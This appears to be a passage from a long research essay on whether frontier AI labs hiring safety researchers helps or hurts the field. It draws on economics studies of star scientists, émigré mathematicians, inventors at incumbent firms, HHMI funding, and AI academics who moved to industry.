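Neither group of economists studied safety researchers, so applying their findings to the field is an inference. The most important difference is that a star who joins a lab, unlike one who dies, is still active. If outsiders stay away because they don't want to compete with a leading figure, they have little reason to enter when that figure gains a lot of computing power and early access to new models. Meanwhile, the star may publish less detail and have less time for outside coauthors. The field could then learn less from the star without becoming any easier for newcomers to enter.

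In the life-science data, collaborators wrote so few of a subfield's articles that a 20.7% fall in their output would reduce the subfield's total by only about 2% if nobody else wrote more. In a field as small as alignment research, a leading figure may have worked with a much larger share of the people on a given problem. If collaborators wrote half of the articles, the same fall would reduce the total by about 10%.

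Leaders at a lab also have a say over hiring and computing power, which gives them more direct control than the biologists had. That control doesn't extend outside the company, except over outsiders who need to study an unreleased model. Azoulay and colleagues expect that where research requires expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for using it will tend to favour insiders. They found rises and falls of similar size in subfields that relied heavily on clinical trials, the closest thing to such research in their data. But those subfields made up only a tenth of the sample, and the estimates are imprecise.

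Safety research is also young, and it has several leaders. Biologists in the subfields studied agreed on the central questions, which newcomers could tackle with ideas from elsewhere. Safety researchers still disagree about what the central questions are, so newcomers have less established opinion to challenge and less to build on. The economists suggest that gatekeeping may even help a new field by giving people shared assumptions and methods, so that their work adds up. Where several people lead, no single one may be prominent enough to put others off. In the life sciences, entry rose by only 7% after the death of a star who had written a small share of the subfield's articles. Having several leaders protects newcomers less if an area's leaders all end up at the same two or three companies.

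Safety research has plenty of applicants, so a shortage of posts and experienced supervisors probably keeps most people out, rather than fear of a famous rival. In this respect the field looks more like American mathematics in the 1990s than like the biologists' subfields.

### The case that a departure frees space

If a shortage of posts is the main obstacle, a star researcher's move to a lab could help those outside by freeing a post, some grant money and some good students. The best evidence for this comes from the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union when colleagues left. Those colleagues had moved to better-funded employers and kept working, as researchers who join a lab do.

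Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Which Peers Matter?*, followed about 11,000 of the mathematicians who stayed. The topics that lost the most people might have differed from others anyway, so the economists used the fact that Jewish mathematicians had stronger reasons to leave. Among mathematicians whose surnames were listed in an encyclopedia of Russian Jews, 17.4% emigrated, compared with 7.8% of the rest. Topics with many of these mathematicians therefore lost more people for reasons that had little to do with the state of the research.

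For every additional 10 percentage points of the papers on a mathematician's topics that émigrés had written, that mathematician published about 7% to 8% more after they left. If émigrés had written 10 of every 100 papers on a topic, a gain of 7% to 8% on the stayers' 90 papers would be 6 or 7 papers. The stayers would then make up for about two-thirds of the loss, while the émigrés went on publishing abroad. This estimate is rough because it compares stayers with others who lost fewer competitors, at a time when funding for Soviet science was in disarray. Part of the gain could have come from space that émigrés left in Russian journals, but the stayers also published more in about forty leading international journals, where the émigrés still competed with them.

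Among the 5% of stayers with the best collaborators, however, output fell by 8% for every 10% of their collaborators who left. Losing collaborators made no clear difference to the average stayer. This fits the evidence from the life sciences, where a leading scientist's death hurt close collaborators and helped researchers who had not worked with the scientist. If the pattern carries over to safety research, a lab hiring a star would hurt the star's closest outside partners and help people who had been competing with the star for jobs and grants.

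However, a safety researcher who joins a lab may leave fewer openings for others than an émigré did. The émigrés no longer applied for Soviet jobs or took on Soviet students. The safety researcher also gives up a university post, but may still submit papers to the same conferences and compete for the same readers' attention. Researchers outside the labs might respond by changing topics, as the American mathematicians did, and work on subjects the labs neglect. That would broaden the field, but they would need time to learn a new subject.

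Much also depends on what the star's old employer and donors do next. A university can give the vacant post to another safety researcher, perhaps one with a different approach, or move it to another subject. A donor who paid for the star's group can support a new one or decide that the labs are now handling the problem adequately.

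## What higher pay and longer funding did to the output of inventors and biologists

When a lab hires a safety researcher, how much the field gains depends on how much the researcher produces there. Studies of talented people have found mixed results on whether better pay and more resources raise output. American inventors who joined large, old companies earned more but produced less than similar inventors who joined young ones. Biologists who received long, flexible funding from a private institute produced many more highly cited papers than similar biologists who relied on ordinary grants.

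### Inventors at large, old companies

In *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) linked patents to US Census Bureau job records to follow about 760,000 inventors, who held 3.6 million patents granted between 2000 and 2016. The share of inventors working for incumbents, defined as firms at least 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees, rose from 48.9% in 2000 to 57.3% in 2016. The share at young firms, defined as those less than six years old, fell from 14% to 7.5%. Inventors also changed jobs less often, and the proportion who founded a company in a given year fell by 44%.

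Inventors at incumbents applied for slightly more patents than those at young firms, but their work drew about a third fewer citations. Because the two kinds of firm may simply attract different people, Akcigit and Goldschlag paired each inventor hired by a young firm, where possible, with one hired by an incumbent in the same sector and quarter who had a similar record in each of the previous four years. If several candidates fitted, they chose the one closest in age and past record. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed after the move.

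| Outcome after the move | Incumbent hires compared with young-firm hires |
|---|---|
| Earnings | +12.6% |
| Patent applications (later granted) | −6% |
| Citations to the inventor's patents | −12% |
| Citations per application | −11% |
| Share of citations that go to the employer's own patents | +38% |

Akcigit and Goldschlag summarise these results as a 6% to 11% fall in innovative output. The last row suggests that inventors hired by incumbents did more work that built on what their employer already had. A company with many patents will cite itself more often by chance, but in a simulation, chance accounted for only about a tenth of the increase in self-citation.

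The gap in patent applications widened from about 4% in the year of the move to about 8% four years later. Output fell after the move in both groups, by about 21% among inventors who joined young firms and 27% among those who joined incumbents. Both groups probably declined because the economists left out inventors with no recent patents, so everyone in the sample started from a productive period. The choice of employer therefore made a fairly small difference to a decline that was happening anyway.

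Akcigit and Goldschlag calculate that, across the whole economy, the shift of inventors from young firms to incumbents was associated with 0.6% more patent applications and 5.3% fewer citations. NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* (2023), a short summary of their paper, gives the rise in applications as almost 6%, which appears to be an error.

### Paying an inventor not to build

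Akcigit and Goldschlag use an argument that the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962 to explain why a company might pay more for someone who produces less. A company that already dominates a market gains less from a better product than a newcomer would, because the new product partly replaces sales of its old one. Marginal Revolution's *The Arrow Replacement Effect and the Dynamics of US Inventors* points out that such a company may therefore be willing to pay to prevent an innovation.

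Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its existing product. An inventor at a startup has an idea for a better version that would take over the market and earn 110, but would cost 15 to build. The startup would gain

110 − 15 = 95.

The incumbent would have to give up the 100 it already earns, so by building the same idea it would gain

110 − 15 − 100 = −5.

The incumbent has no reason to build the idea, but it will lose its 100 if the startup does. It will therefore pay up to 100 to hire the inventor, while the startup can offer at most 95. In Akcigit and Goldschlag's model, if the inventor and the employer have equal bargaining power, the incumbent pays 97.5. Without the incumbent's offer, the inventor would have split the gain of 95 with the startup and received 47.5. The inventor therefore earns 50 more by joining the incumbent, and the incumbent keeps 2.5, but nobody builds the better product.

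The incumbent does better by shelving the idea if it costs between 10 and 110 to build. If it cost less, the incumbent would build it too, and if it cost more, nobody would.

These figures leave out what customers gain from a better product and what later inventors might have learned from it. They count only profits, so shelving the idea may look sensible, since it costs 15 and adds only 10 to the market's profits. In safety research the omission could be large, because much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who never pay the lab.

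The model correctly predicts that inventors hired by incumbents will earn more and invent less, but the real effects are much milder. In the model, an inventor poached by an incumbent produces nothing, whereas the real inventors applied for only about 6% fewer patents. A fall of about that size would occur if incumbents shelved every idea from one hire in fifteen and the rest worked as usual, or if all the hires became slightly less productive. Akcigit and Goldschlag did not observe any company shelving an idea, and they say their estimates are not causal.

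### Other explanations for the fall

Patent data omit work that a company keeps secret. A large manufacturer may use a new process in its own factories without patenting it, and the inventor will then look less productive than before. Secrecy alone would explain why the patents that incumbents did file drew fewer citations only if incumbents hid their best inventions and patented the rest. Patent data can also overstate an inventor's output, because large companies sometimes patent minor inventions to keep competitors away.

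The inventors may also have differed in ways their records don't show. All of them had changed jobs, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that people who move differ from people who stay, but they had chosen different kinds of employer. Someone who wanted a quieter life might have preferred a large company, and would have slowed down at any employer. Matching inventors on past patents cannot account for such preferences.

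The same problem arises when comparing researchers in industry with those at universities. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred jobs in industry cared more about salary and access to resources, and less about the rewards of academic science, than those who preferred academia. If safety researchers sort themselves similarly, comparisons of lab staff with academics need to account for these preferences as well as for past output.

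Akcigit and Goldschlag could rule out some other explanations. Promotion into management would raise a person's pay and leave less time for inventing, but managers made up only 23% of the inventors at incumbents, compared with 31% at young firms. The time it takes to learn a new technology doesn't seem to be the reason either, because incumbent hires were slightly less likely than the others to patent in a field new to them.

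The 12.6% gap in earnings is uncertain because wage records can omit shares, expected promotions and other later rewards. If young firms pay a larger part of their staff's compensation in shares, the true gap could be smaller. Akcigit and Goldschlag also matched inventors separately for each outcome, and the earnings sample was less than a fifth the size of the patent application sample, so the figures for pay and output describe partly different people.

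The number of employees may also matter less than what they do. In *Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities*, Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026) matched the patents of more than 500,000 American inventors to their employment histories. When a firm had 10% more inventors, each inventor's citation-weighted output was 2.2% higher. When it had 10% more employees who were not inventors, the inventors' output was about 0.7% lower. These estimates account for lasting differences between individuals and between firms.

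A firm might hire more inventors because its existing ones are doing well, which would exaggerate the estimated benefit of having more co-workers. To address this, Jin and colleagues studied firms that had long recruited from particular university programmes, and used changes in the number of inventors those programmes produced. The estimated effect then more than doubled. The benefit came from co-workers in the same technical field, and inventors in other fields made no clear difference. Having more inventors elsewhere in the same city did not help either, once the economists accounted for which firms were there. They could match only a third of inventors to a job history, and their results are recent conference findings.

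These results support the idea that sharing an employer can help people who work on related problems, although life scientists who shared an institution with a star lost no more than others when the star died. They also suggest that a large safety team could make its members more productive, while rapid growth in sales and administration might make them less productive.

Frontier labs don't fit well into Akcigit and Goldschlag's categories. Google is old and large enough to be an incumbent, Anthropic still counts as young because it was founded in 2021, and OpenAI falls between the two groups. Akcigit and Goldschlag report that the highest-impact patents come from large young firms, the group Anthropic most resembles. A young lab may still behave like an incumbent if it has a profitable product to protect, since Arrow's argument depends on existing profits rather than age. But the 6% to 11%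 fall is not a forecast for safety researchers who join a frontier lab.

Evidence from company takeovers also suggests that shelving is not the usual outcome. A study by Zili Yang, summarized in Clancy's *Innovation Job Market Papers 2025 (1/2)*, compared completed takeovers of American technology companies with deals that fell through for unrelated reasons. After a completed takeover, other firms cited the acquired company's earlier patents more, and young firms were no less able to build on them. Those patents were already public, though, so the buyer could not have hidden the ideas in them. By analogy, a lab that hires a safety researcher may draw attention to that person's published papers, but outsiders would learn nothing from this about the researcher's later work.

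### How hiring raises costs for everyone else

A large employer can hold back its competitors without shelving its researchers' work. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, describe an incumbent that hires many researchers to drive up wages, so that fewer startups can afford them. The researchers it hires keep working, and some succeed.

Suppose a startup needs one researcher and will earn 100, after the cost of entering the market, if the research succeeds. If the wage is 20, the startup needs at least a 20% chance of success to break even. If the incumbent's hiring raises the wage to 30, the startup needs at least a 30% chance, so a startup with a 25% chance gives up.

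The effect on innovation depends on how likely the researcher is to succeed at the incumbent. The economy loses if that chance is only 15%, but gains if it is 35%, even with one fewer startup. Higher wages also encourage more people to become researchers. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fitted a fuller version of their model to American data, the loss from having fewer startups outweighed the benefit of having more researchers, because incumbents were less efficient at research than the startups they displaced.

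An incumbent also has a reason to hold wages down, since it has to pay them. In the model, its wish to deter startups is stronger when new products are only slightly better than old ones and when entering the market is expensive. How quickly new researchers appear also matters, because if higher pay brought in many of them, an incumbent would have to hire an enormous number of people to keep wages high.

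Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 to estimate how inventors respond to higher rewards in a technical field. They measured the rewards in each field by how much the stock market valued its patents, adjusted for the number of coinventors and the chance of getting a patent. A 10% increase in rewards brought only about 1.4% more inventors into a field in the short run. The figure was 1.7% up to 1995 and 0.7% afterwards, perhaps because researchers have become more specialised and find it harder to switch fields. Over ten years, the response was larger, between about 1.2% and 3%.

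They also found that fewer new firms appeared in an industry after its established companies had spent more on research. Their estimates imply that doubling this spending was associated with a drop of about half a percentage point in the average yearly rate of new firms over the next five years. Their text describes a much larger effect, apparently because they misread a logarithm. The link was stronger in industries where the supply of researchers responded less to rewards. These are correlations, and established companies may also spend more on research when an industry is maturing and has less room for newcomers.

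Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and their number probably grows only slowly when pay rises. If so, a lab's hiring will raise costs for nonprofits and universities, whatever its motive. For example, a nonprofit with $3 million a year for researchers can employ 15 at $200,000 each, but only 10 if competition from labs pushes the cost to $300,000. Many nonprofits won't fully match the labs' pay and will lose some of their experienced staff instead.

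A nonprofit that studies alignment poses little threat to a lab's sales, so a lab has much less reason to hire its staff defensively than to hire a startup's. The effect on the nonprofit's budget is the same whatever the lab's motive for hiring.

### Funding that tolerated failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. If the project had not produced strong results before the grant ended, he would have lost his funding.

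Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked what happens when scientists don't have to take that risk. They studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit that was spending almost 700 million dollars a year. The institute says it funds "people, not projects", and its investigators can change direction freely. Most investigators in the study were first appointed for five years, and those who weren't renewed received two more years of funding while they looked for other support. Investigators also received detailed criticism from leading scientists. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project, and reviewers often wanted preliminary results before approving one.

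The institute was lenient at first. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment at the end of the first term, and 28% of the rest lost it at the end of the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first.

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators whom the institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995, and a comparison group of 393 biologists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Similar panels of senior scientists had chosen the prize winners, but the prizes were single grants too small to replace NIH funding. Before their appointment, the investigators had an average of 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. To make the comparison fairer, the economists gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators and left out 49 scientists who had no good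 counterpart, then compared how each group's output changed.

The appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. Without an adjustment for the investigators' head start, the 97% figure would have been about 160%.

The investigators also changed what they worked on. Of the keywords on their later papers, 8.5% had appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. Their keywords were newer to biology as a whole, by about seven months on average, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

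Azoulay and colleagues argue that the investigators took more risks, noting that they also failed more often. The investigators published about a third more papers that drew fewer citations than anything they had written before. But by the same comparison they published about 25% more papers overall, which explains much of the increase in failures. The number of papers in the least-cited quarter of the field did not clearly change. Scientists also often abandon failed projects without publishing them, so papers are a poor record of failure. The evidence that the investigators had more great successes is much stronger than the evidence that they had more failures.

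The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, so an evaluation at that point would have found no effect from the programme. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. Some told the economists that they had waited until their first renewal before trying something new.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from freedom and how much from money. The investigators had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than scientists who relied on the NIH. The institute's name probably helped only a little, since an appointment hardly changed how often others cited an investigator's older papers. Better students may have mattered more. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the comparison group of prize winners trained about one for every four members. The selection panel may also have chosen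 scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Azoulay and colleagues consider this unlikely, because similar panels had chosen the comparison group, but they cannot rule it out.

A lab can offer a safety researcher a generous budget, but it may not offer the freedom of a Howard Hughes appointment. If managers move people between projects to suit the next model release, the job will have little in common with such an appointment. A job on a team allowed to spend five years on an uncertain idea would come much closer.

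The investigators also stayed at their universities, where they led groups of 10 to 25 students and staff. The institute could therefore concentrate money on a few people without gathering them in one place or taking them away from their colleagues and students. Donors could support safety researchers in the same way, although they could not supply access to unreleased models. The institute appointed only exceptional scientists, so donors would also need to choose well. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the institute's detailed feedback might get worse if the programme grew much larger.

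### What scientists charge for silence

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied biologists who had finished postdoctoral positions or were about to, many of whom had received several job offers. When Stern compared offers made to the same person, those from firms that let researchers follow and publish their own research agenda came with lower pay than those from firms that did not.

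Pay has to be compared across offers to the same person, because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose one biologist can choose between 120,000 dollars with the right to publish and 130,000 without it, while a less sought-after colleague can choose between 70,000 with it and 80,000 without. If the first takes the job with publishing and the second takes the job without, firms that allow publishing will appear to pay 40,000 dollars more, even though both biologists were offered 10,000 less for the job with publishing. Stern's result depended on comparing offers to the same person.

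Later work found that scientists differ greatly in how much extra pay they would want in return for giving up publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who thought highly of their own ability, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to stop publishing and were also more expensive to hire when the job allowed them to publish.

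An employer that wants secrecy can therefore get it cheaply by hiring people who don't mind. In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier summary of the research based on 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach warn that hiring this way may leave the employer with a less able workforce, and that firms are unlikely to attract top scientists without letting them publish. Respondents' reasons for wanting to publish also mattered. Someone who publishes mainly to get a better job may accept lower pay now and expect more later, while someone who wants to advance science may be harder to compensate. Both surveys asked people what they would do, and they might choose differently when faced with a real offer.

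These findings suggest two possible explanations for high pay at a lab. It may partly compensate researchers for limits on what they can say publicly, in which case the most able will demand the most. Or the lab may allow a good deal of publishing and pay well because several employers want the same few people. We can't tell which from pay alone. Comparing offers to the same safety researcher from employers with different publication rules, as Stern did with biologists, would help, but no one has published such a comparison. Some safety researchers may also care more about whether a lab uses their work than about whether outsiders can read it, and they would accept less extra pay for staying silent than their ability suggests.

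### What a lab would use and what it would shelve

No study has tested the model of hiring and shelving on safety research, so applying it to particular kinds of results is inference. Much safety research would be useful to a lab's business. Customers want a coding assistant that follows instructions and doesn't fake its test results, so a lab has good reason to adopt a training method that makes its models more reliable. It also has reason to adopt safeguards that prevent embarrassing misuse, provided they rarely block harmless requests.

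A lab might still keep such a method to itself to stay ahead of other labs. Unlike shelving the method, this benefits the lab's own users, but it leaves competing models less safe than they could be. That is a substantial loss for a field whose goal is to make every advanced model safe, and counting the safety methods the lab uses would not reveal it.

The case is weaker for methods that cost more than they earn. Suppose a better monitoring system would cost a lab 15 in computing power, bring in 10 from cautious customers and prevent 30 of harm to people who aren't customers. Society would gain

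10 + 30 − 15 = 25,

but the lab would lose 5. It might adopt the system anyway out of concern for safety, or because a law made it pay for the harm. A startup would also lose 5, so a profit-seeking company would have no need to poach the inventor in order to keep the idea off the market. The inventor's employer matters for a different reason. A university researcher would probably publish the method, and customers or regulators could then ask why no lab was using it.

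A lab has the most reason to hold back results that lower the value of what it already sells, such as evidence of a flaw it cannot cheaply fix or a test on which its models do worse than a competitor's. Arrow's argument applies most closely to a safer way of building AI systems that would make the lab's existing models obsolete. A newcomer with no models to protect would be eager to develop it, but the lab would have to write off much of what it had spent.

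Shelving a result outright would be harder for a lab than for the incumbent in the model. The incumbent has no competitors and faces one inventor, but frontier labs compete with each other, and a researcher at another lab or a university may find the same result. Many safety researchers entered the field because they worry about the harm AI could do, and they may object or resign if their employer suppresses a warning. A lab known for this would also have to pay more to hire the people it most wants, if they value openness as much as the most able scientists in the surveys did.

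Researchers could look for signs of shelving by comparing what people publish before and after they join a lab. If the lab were only keeping them busy, they should publish less on every topic. If it were holding back unwelcome results, their papers about weaknesses in its products should fall much more than their papers about methods it can use. The study would need to allow for changes in people's interests, and it could not count findings that are never disclosed outside the company.

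## AI academics who moved to companies

Economists have compared what AI researchers published before and after they joined a company, though not for safety researchers in particular. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracks 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. Academics who moved to industry got much larger pay rises than those who moved to another university. Judging by that comparison, within three years they were also publishing about 65% fewer papers than they would have otherwise.

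### Linking papers to pay

Publication records don't show what happens to researchers who stop publishing. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this problem by linking Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of academic papers, to US Census Bureau records of people's employers and earnings. Because several people often share a name, the economists searched for people with the author's name within 50 miles of the institution listed on the paper, and kept those who had worked there within two years of publication. They matched 63% of all paper-author pairs.

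They counted people as AI researchers if they had published most often in AI or one of six related fields, such as machine learning and data science. "Industry" meant any employer other than a university or similar school, so staff at a safety nonprofit such as METR would count as working in industry.

By this definition, industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Its share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%. Part of the reason for the gap is that people counted as researchers from their first paper onwards, even if they published once as a student and then became software engineers. Universities also gained researchers. Between the early 2000s and about 2020, the number of AI researchers in the data grew from 3,800 to 12,000 at universities and from 3,500 to 22,500 in industry.

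The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. By 2021 it was 6.6% for those under 40 and 1.1% for everyone else. Some of the younger people who left were probably students finishing their degrees, because the data include students who worked as paid teaching or research assistants at universities. After 2017, young researchers moved to large, old firms more often, while their moves to other firms stayed level.

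### The gap in earnings

The table shows the earnings that only the top 1% or top 10% of AI researchers in each sector exceeded, in 2015 dollars.

| Group | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Universities, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

At the top 1% level, the pay gap between industry and universities grew roughly fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, it grew by 75%. The industry figures are probably too low because the records include shares and options only once they have been paid out as wages, which leaves out unexercised options and any later rise in the value of the shares.

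Most AI researchers earned far less than this. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The top 1% in industry and the top 1% at universities are different people, so the pay gap between them is a poor guide to what a given academic would gain by leaving.

### What changed after a move

Akcigit and colleagues estimated the effect of leaving academia with an event study, which makes a separate difference-in-differences comparison for each year before and after an event. They compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics of the same age and field who changed universities. Everyone in the comparison had changed jobs, as in the study of inventors hired by incumbents.

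The economists looked at three years on either side of the move, leaving out the year before it because people may work less while they look for a job. They included only people who had spent at least four years in academia and then stayed in industry for at least three years after the year of the move, so the sample excludes anyone who soon returned to a university.

Before moving, researchers who joined companies published an average of 2.09 papers a year, compared with 3.39 for those who changed universities. The first group also earned about 37% less, which suggests that many were students, postdocs or junior staff. Still, the two groups' output followed similar trends in the years before the move.

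The results come out of the statistical model as coefficients on a logarithmic scale. For papers, the coefficient three years after the move is −1.04. To turn it into a percentage, one raises e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient and subtracts 1:

- papers: e^(−1.04) − 1 ≈ 0.35 − 1, a fall of 65%
- patents: e^(1.84) − 1 ≈ 6.30 − 1, a rise of 530%
- earnings: e^(0.49) − 1 ≈ 1.63 − 1, a rise of 63%

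All three changes are relative to people who moved between universities. If those people's output had stayed level, the average industry mover would have gone from 2.09 papers a year to

2.09 × 0.35 ≈ 0.7,

and from 0.06 patents a year to

0.06 × 6.30 ≈ 0.4.

The 530% rise in patents is small in absolute terms. A typical mover lost more than one paper a year and gained about a third of a patent. The share who patented anything in a given year rose by 6 percentage points from 4%, so about nine in ten still patented nothing. The patent estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 120% to 1,700%. For papers, the interval is a fall of between 57% and 71%.

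The fall in papers grew from about 25% in the year of the move to 49% a year later and 59% the year after that, which is consistent with people gradually finishing and publishing their university projects. The chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. Akcigit and colleagues call this a reduction of one-third, but from a starting point of 65% it is closer to a half.

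They interpret these changes as a shift from open science to proprietary work. That is plausible, but papers and patents cannot show what researchers do inside a company. Some may do excellent research that stays secret, others may build products or manage people, and a few may do little. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* discusses a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, who argue that large companies sometimes hire leading AI researchers mainly to keep them from rivals. Idleness is unlikely to explain the whole fall in papers, since patents rose, but so few of the movers patented anything that this evidence is inconclusive.

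The event study's results also may not apply to today's frontier labs. The last moves it covers took place in 2018, three years before Anthropic was founded, and most of the movers probably never worked at a frontier lab. The estimates are also averages, so they may not fit every researcher. A star whom several companies want may be able to insist on the right to publish, while a new graduate usually can't.

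### Who the companies hired

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, linked papers from 89 computer science conferences to the online career profiles of about 150,000 authors. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% were working at one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) three years later, and 26% held a tenure-track job, a university post that can become permanent. Of those who finished in 2020, 11% were at one of the six companies three years later and 15% held a tenure-track job.

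Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether publishing a paper helps someone get hired by one of these companies. They used submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes reviews even of rejected papers. Accepted authors tend to be stronger researchers, so simply comparing them with rejected authors would prove little. But decisions on borderline papers involve a good deal of luck. When another leading AI conference had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of those the first had accepted.

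The economists studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. They excluded those already working at one of the six companies, and gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in their referees' scores, past publications and job history. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the companies by 2.9 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs, the increase was 9.4 points after three years, compared with about 2 points for more established academics. Among students and postdocs, only men saw this lasting increase, while acceptance helped women get tenure-track jobs instead.

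Large companies therefore select promising researchers much as universities do, often at the same career stage. If frontier labs do this with safety researchers, a simple count of papers per person will overstate the labs' productivity.

Miserocchi and colleagues also compared the publications of people who moved to one of the six companies with those of people who took tenure-track jobs. Before the move, the future company researchers had published almost twice as much in the main AI fields. Five years afterwards, their total output was about 57% lower than the comparison implies it would have been otherwise, with AI papers down 46% and other computer science papers down 65%. The economists estimate that about 1,050 more AI papers and 1,978 more other papers would be published each year if people had not chosen these companies over universities.

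They advise caution about those totals, because output had been rising faster among the people who went to companies. The estimate is too high if those people were working unusually hard to get hired, since their output would have dropped back anyway, and too low if their output would have kept rising. Some of the difference may also arise because tenure-track staff at universities have to publish to keep their jobs.

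Both studies found that researchers published less than half as much as expected. Because the studies used different sources and comparison groups, the large fall in public output is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. This drop is also much larger than the 6% fall in patent applications among inventors hired by incumbents, although that figure came from comparing two kinds of company.

### Whether the remaining papers were better

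Fewer papers could be just as useful if each were better, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) found that, over the previous decade, AI papers from companies consistently had more impact than those from universities. The study could not determine how much of this advantage came from companies hiring people who were already successful.

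Two studies followed AI academics as they moved to companies. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that researchers' citations rose after they joined a company, but that the gain shrank the longer they stayed. A later study by some of the same authors, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), found that people's work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. It also found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move.

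*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay first published in *Nature* and republished on Schneier on Security, cites the 2025 study's finding that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The ratio is so large partly because the two groups differ in both career length and citations, and it does not mean that most highly cited young researchers left.

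Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies became more likely to produce AI work that ranked among the most-cited 10%, and less likely to produce work that highly cited in other areas of computer science. This seems to conflict with the 2025 finding, but the economists measured it only among researchers whose work had been cited at least once, and people who moved became about 10 percentage points less likely to have any cited work.

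Among researchers with cited work, the share whose work is highly cited can rise even as their number falls. Suppose that 60 out of 100 researchers have cited work in a given year, and 12 of those 60 (20%) have work in the top group. After they join a company, only 50 have cited work, and 11 of those (22%) are in the top group. Companies may also let people publish mainly impressive results, which would raise the average quality of the papers without improving the research.

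Citations are an awkward measure of contributions to safety research, because a paper that introduces a widely used model will get thousands of them whether or not it helps anyone understand how to make the model safe.

### Students whose professors left

Professors who join a company teach less or stop teaching. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied universities that lost AI professors between 2004 and 2018. Students from those universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear when the departing professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

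*The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021), an account written before the research was published, reports that the economists identified 211 professors who had left fully or partly for industry and studied 177 AI startups whose founders had graduated from 69 North American universities. The departures harmed PhD students more than other students, and the harm was greatest for those who enrolled after the professor had left. German mathematics students in the 1930s likewise suffered for years after their departments lost professors.

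Gofman found no measurable effect on the number of startups when universities replaced a professor who had left with someone of similar standing. The harm was worse when the replacement came from a lower-ranked university or did not have tenure.

Professors who joined a company but kept a university post did more harm than those who left completely. Gofman argues that they had less time for students but still kept the university from hiring a full-time successor. They also tended to be the most prominent professors, so their students had more to lose. Such arrangements have become a little more common. Akcigit and colleagues report that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, excluding most consulting.

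Dividing 211 departures by type of replacement and type of exit leaves few cases in each group, so these comparisons are less reliable than the overall result. Founding a startup is also very different from becoming a good researcher, and a student might miss out on the knowledge needed for one but still learn the other from someone else. Gofman and Jin's results are best read as evidence that professors pass on specialised knowledge that students cannot easily get elsewhere.

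### The range of topics

A field can also become narrower when companies employ more of its researchers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They used software to sort the words in the papers' abstracts into topics, kept the 557 that were specific enough to be informative, and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic. They also added DeepMind and OpenAI papers from the companies' websites, because the databases they used had misclassified one company and omitted the other.

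One of their measures adds up the squares of each topic's share of the papers. If a group of researchers spreads its work evenly over four topics, the result is

4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

If it puts 70% of its work into one topic and 10% into each of the others, the result is

0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52.

A higher number means a narrower group. Klinger and colleagues also used measures that account for how different the topics are, since working on two kinds of image recognition is less varied than working on image recognition and law.

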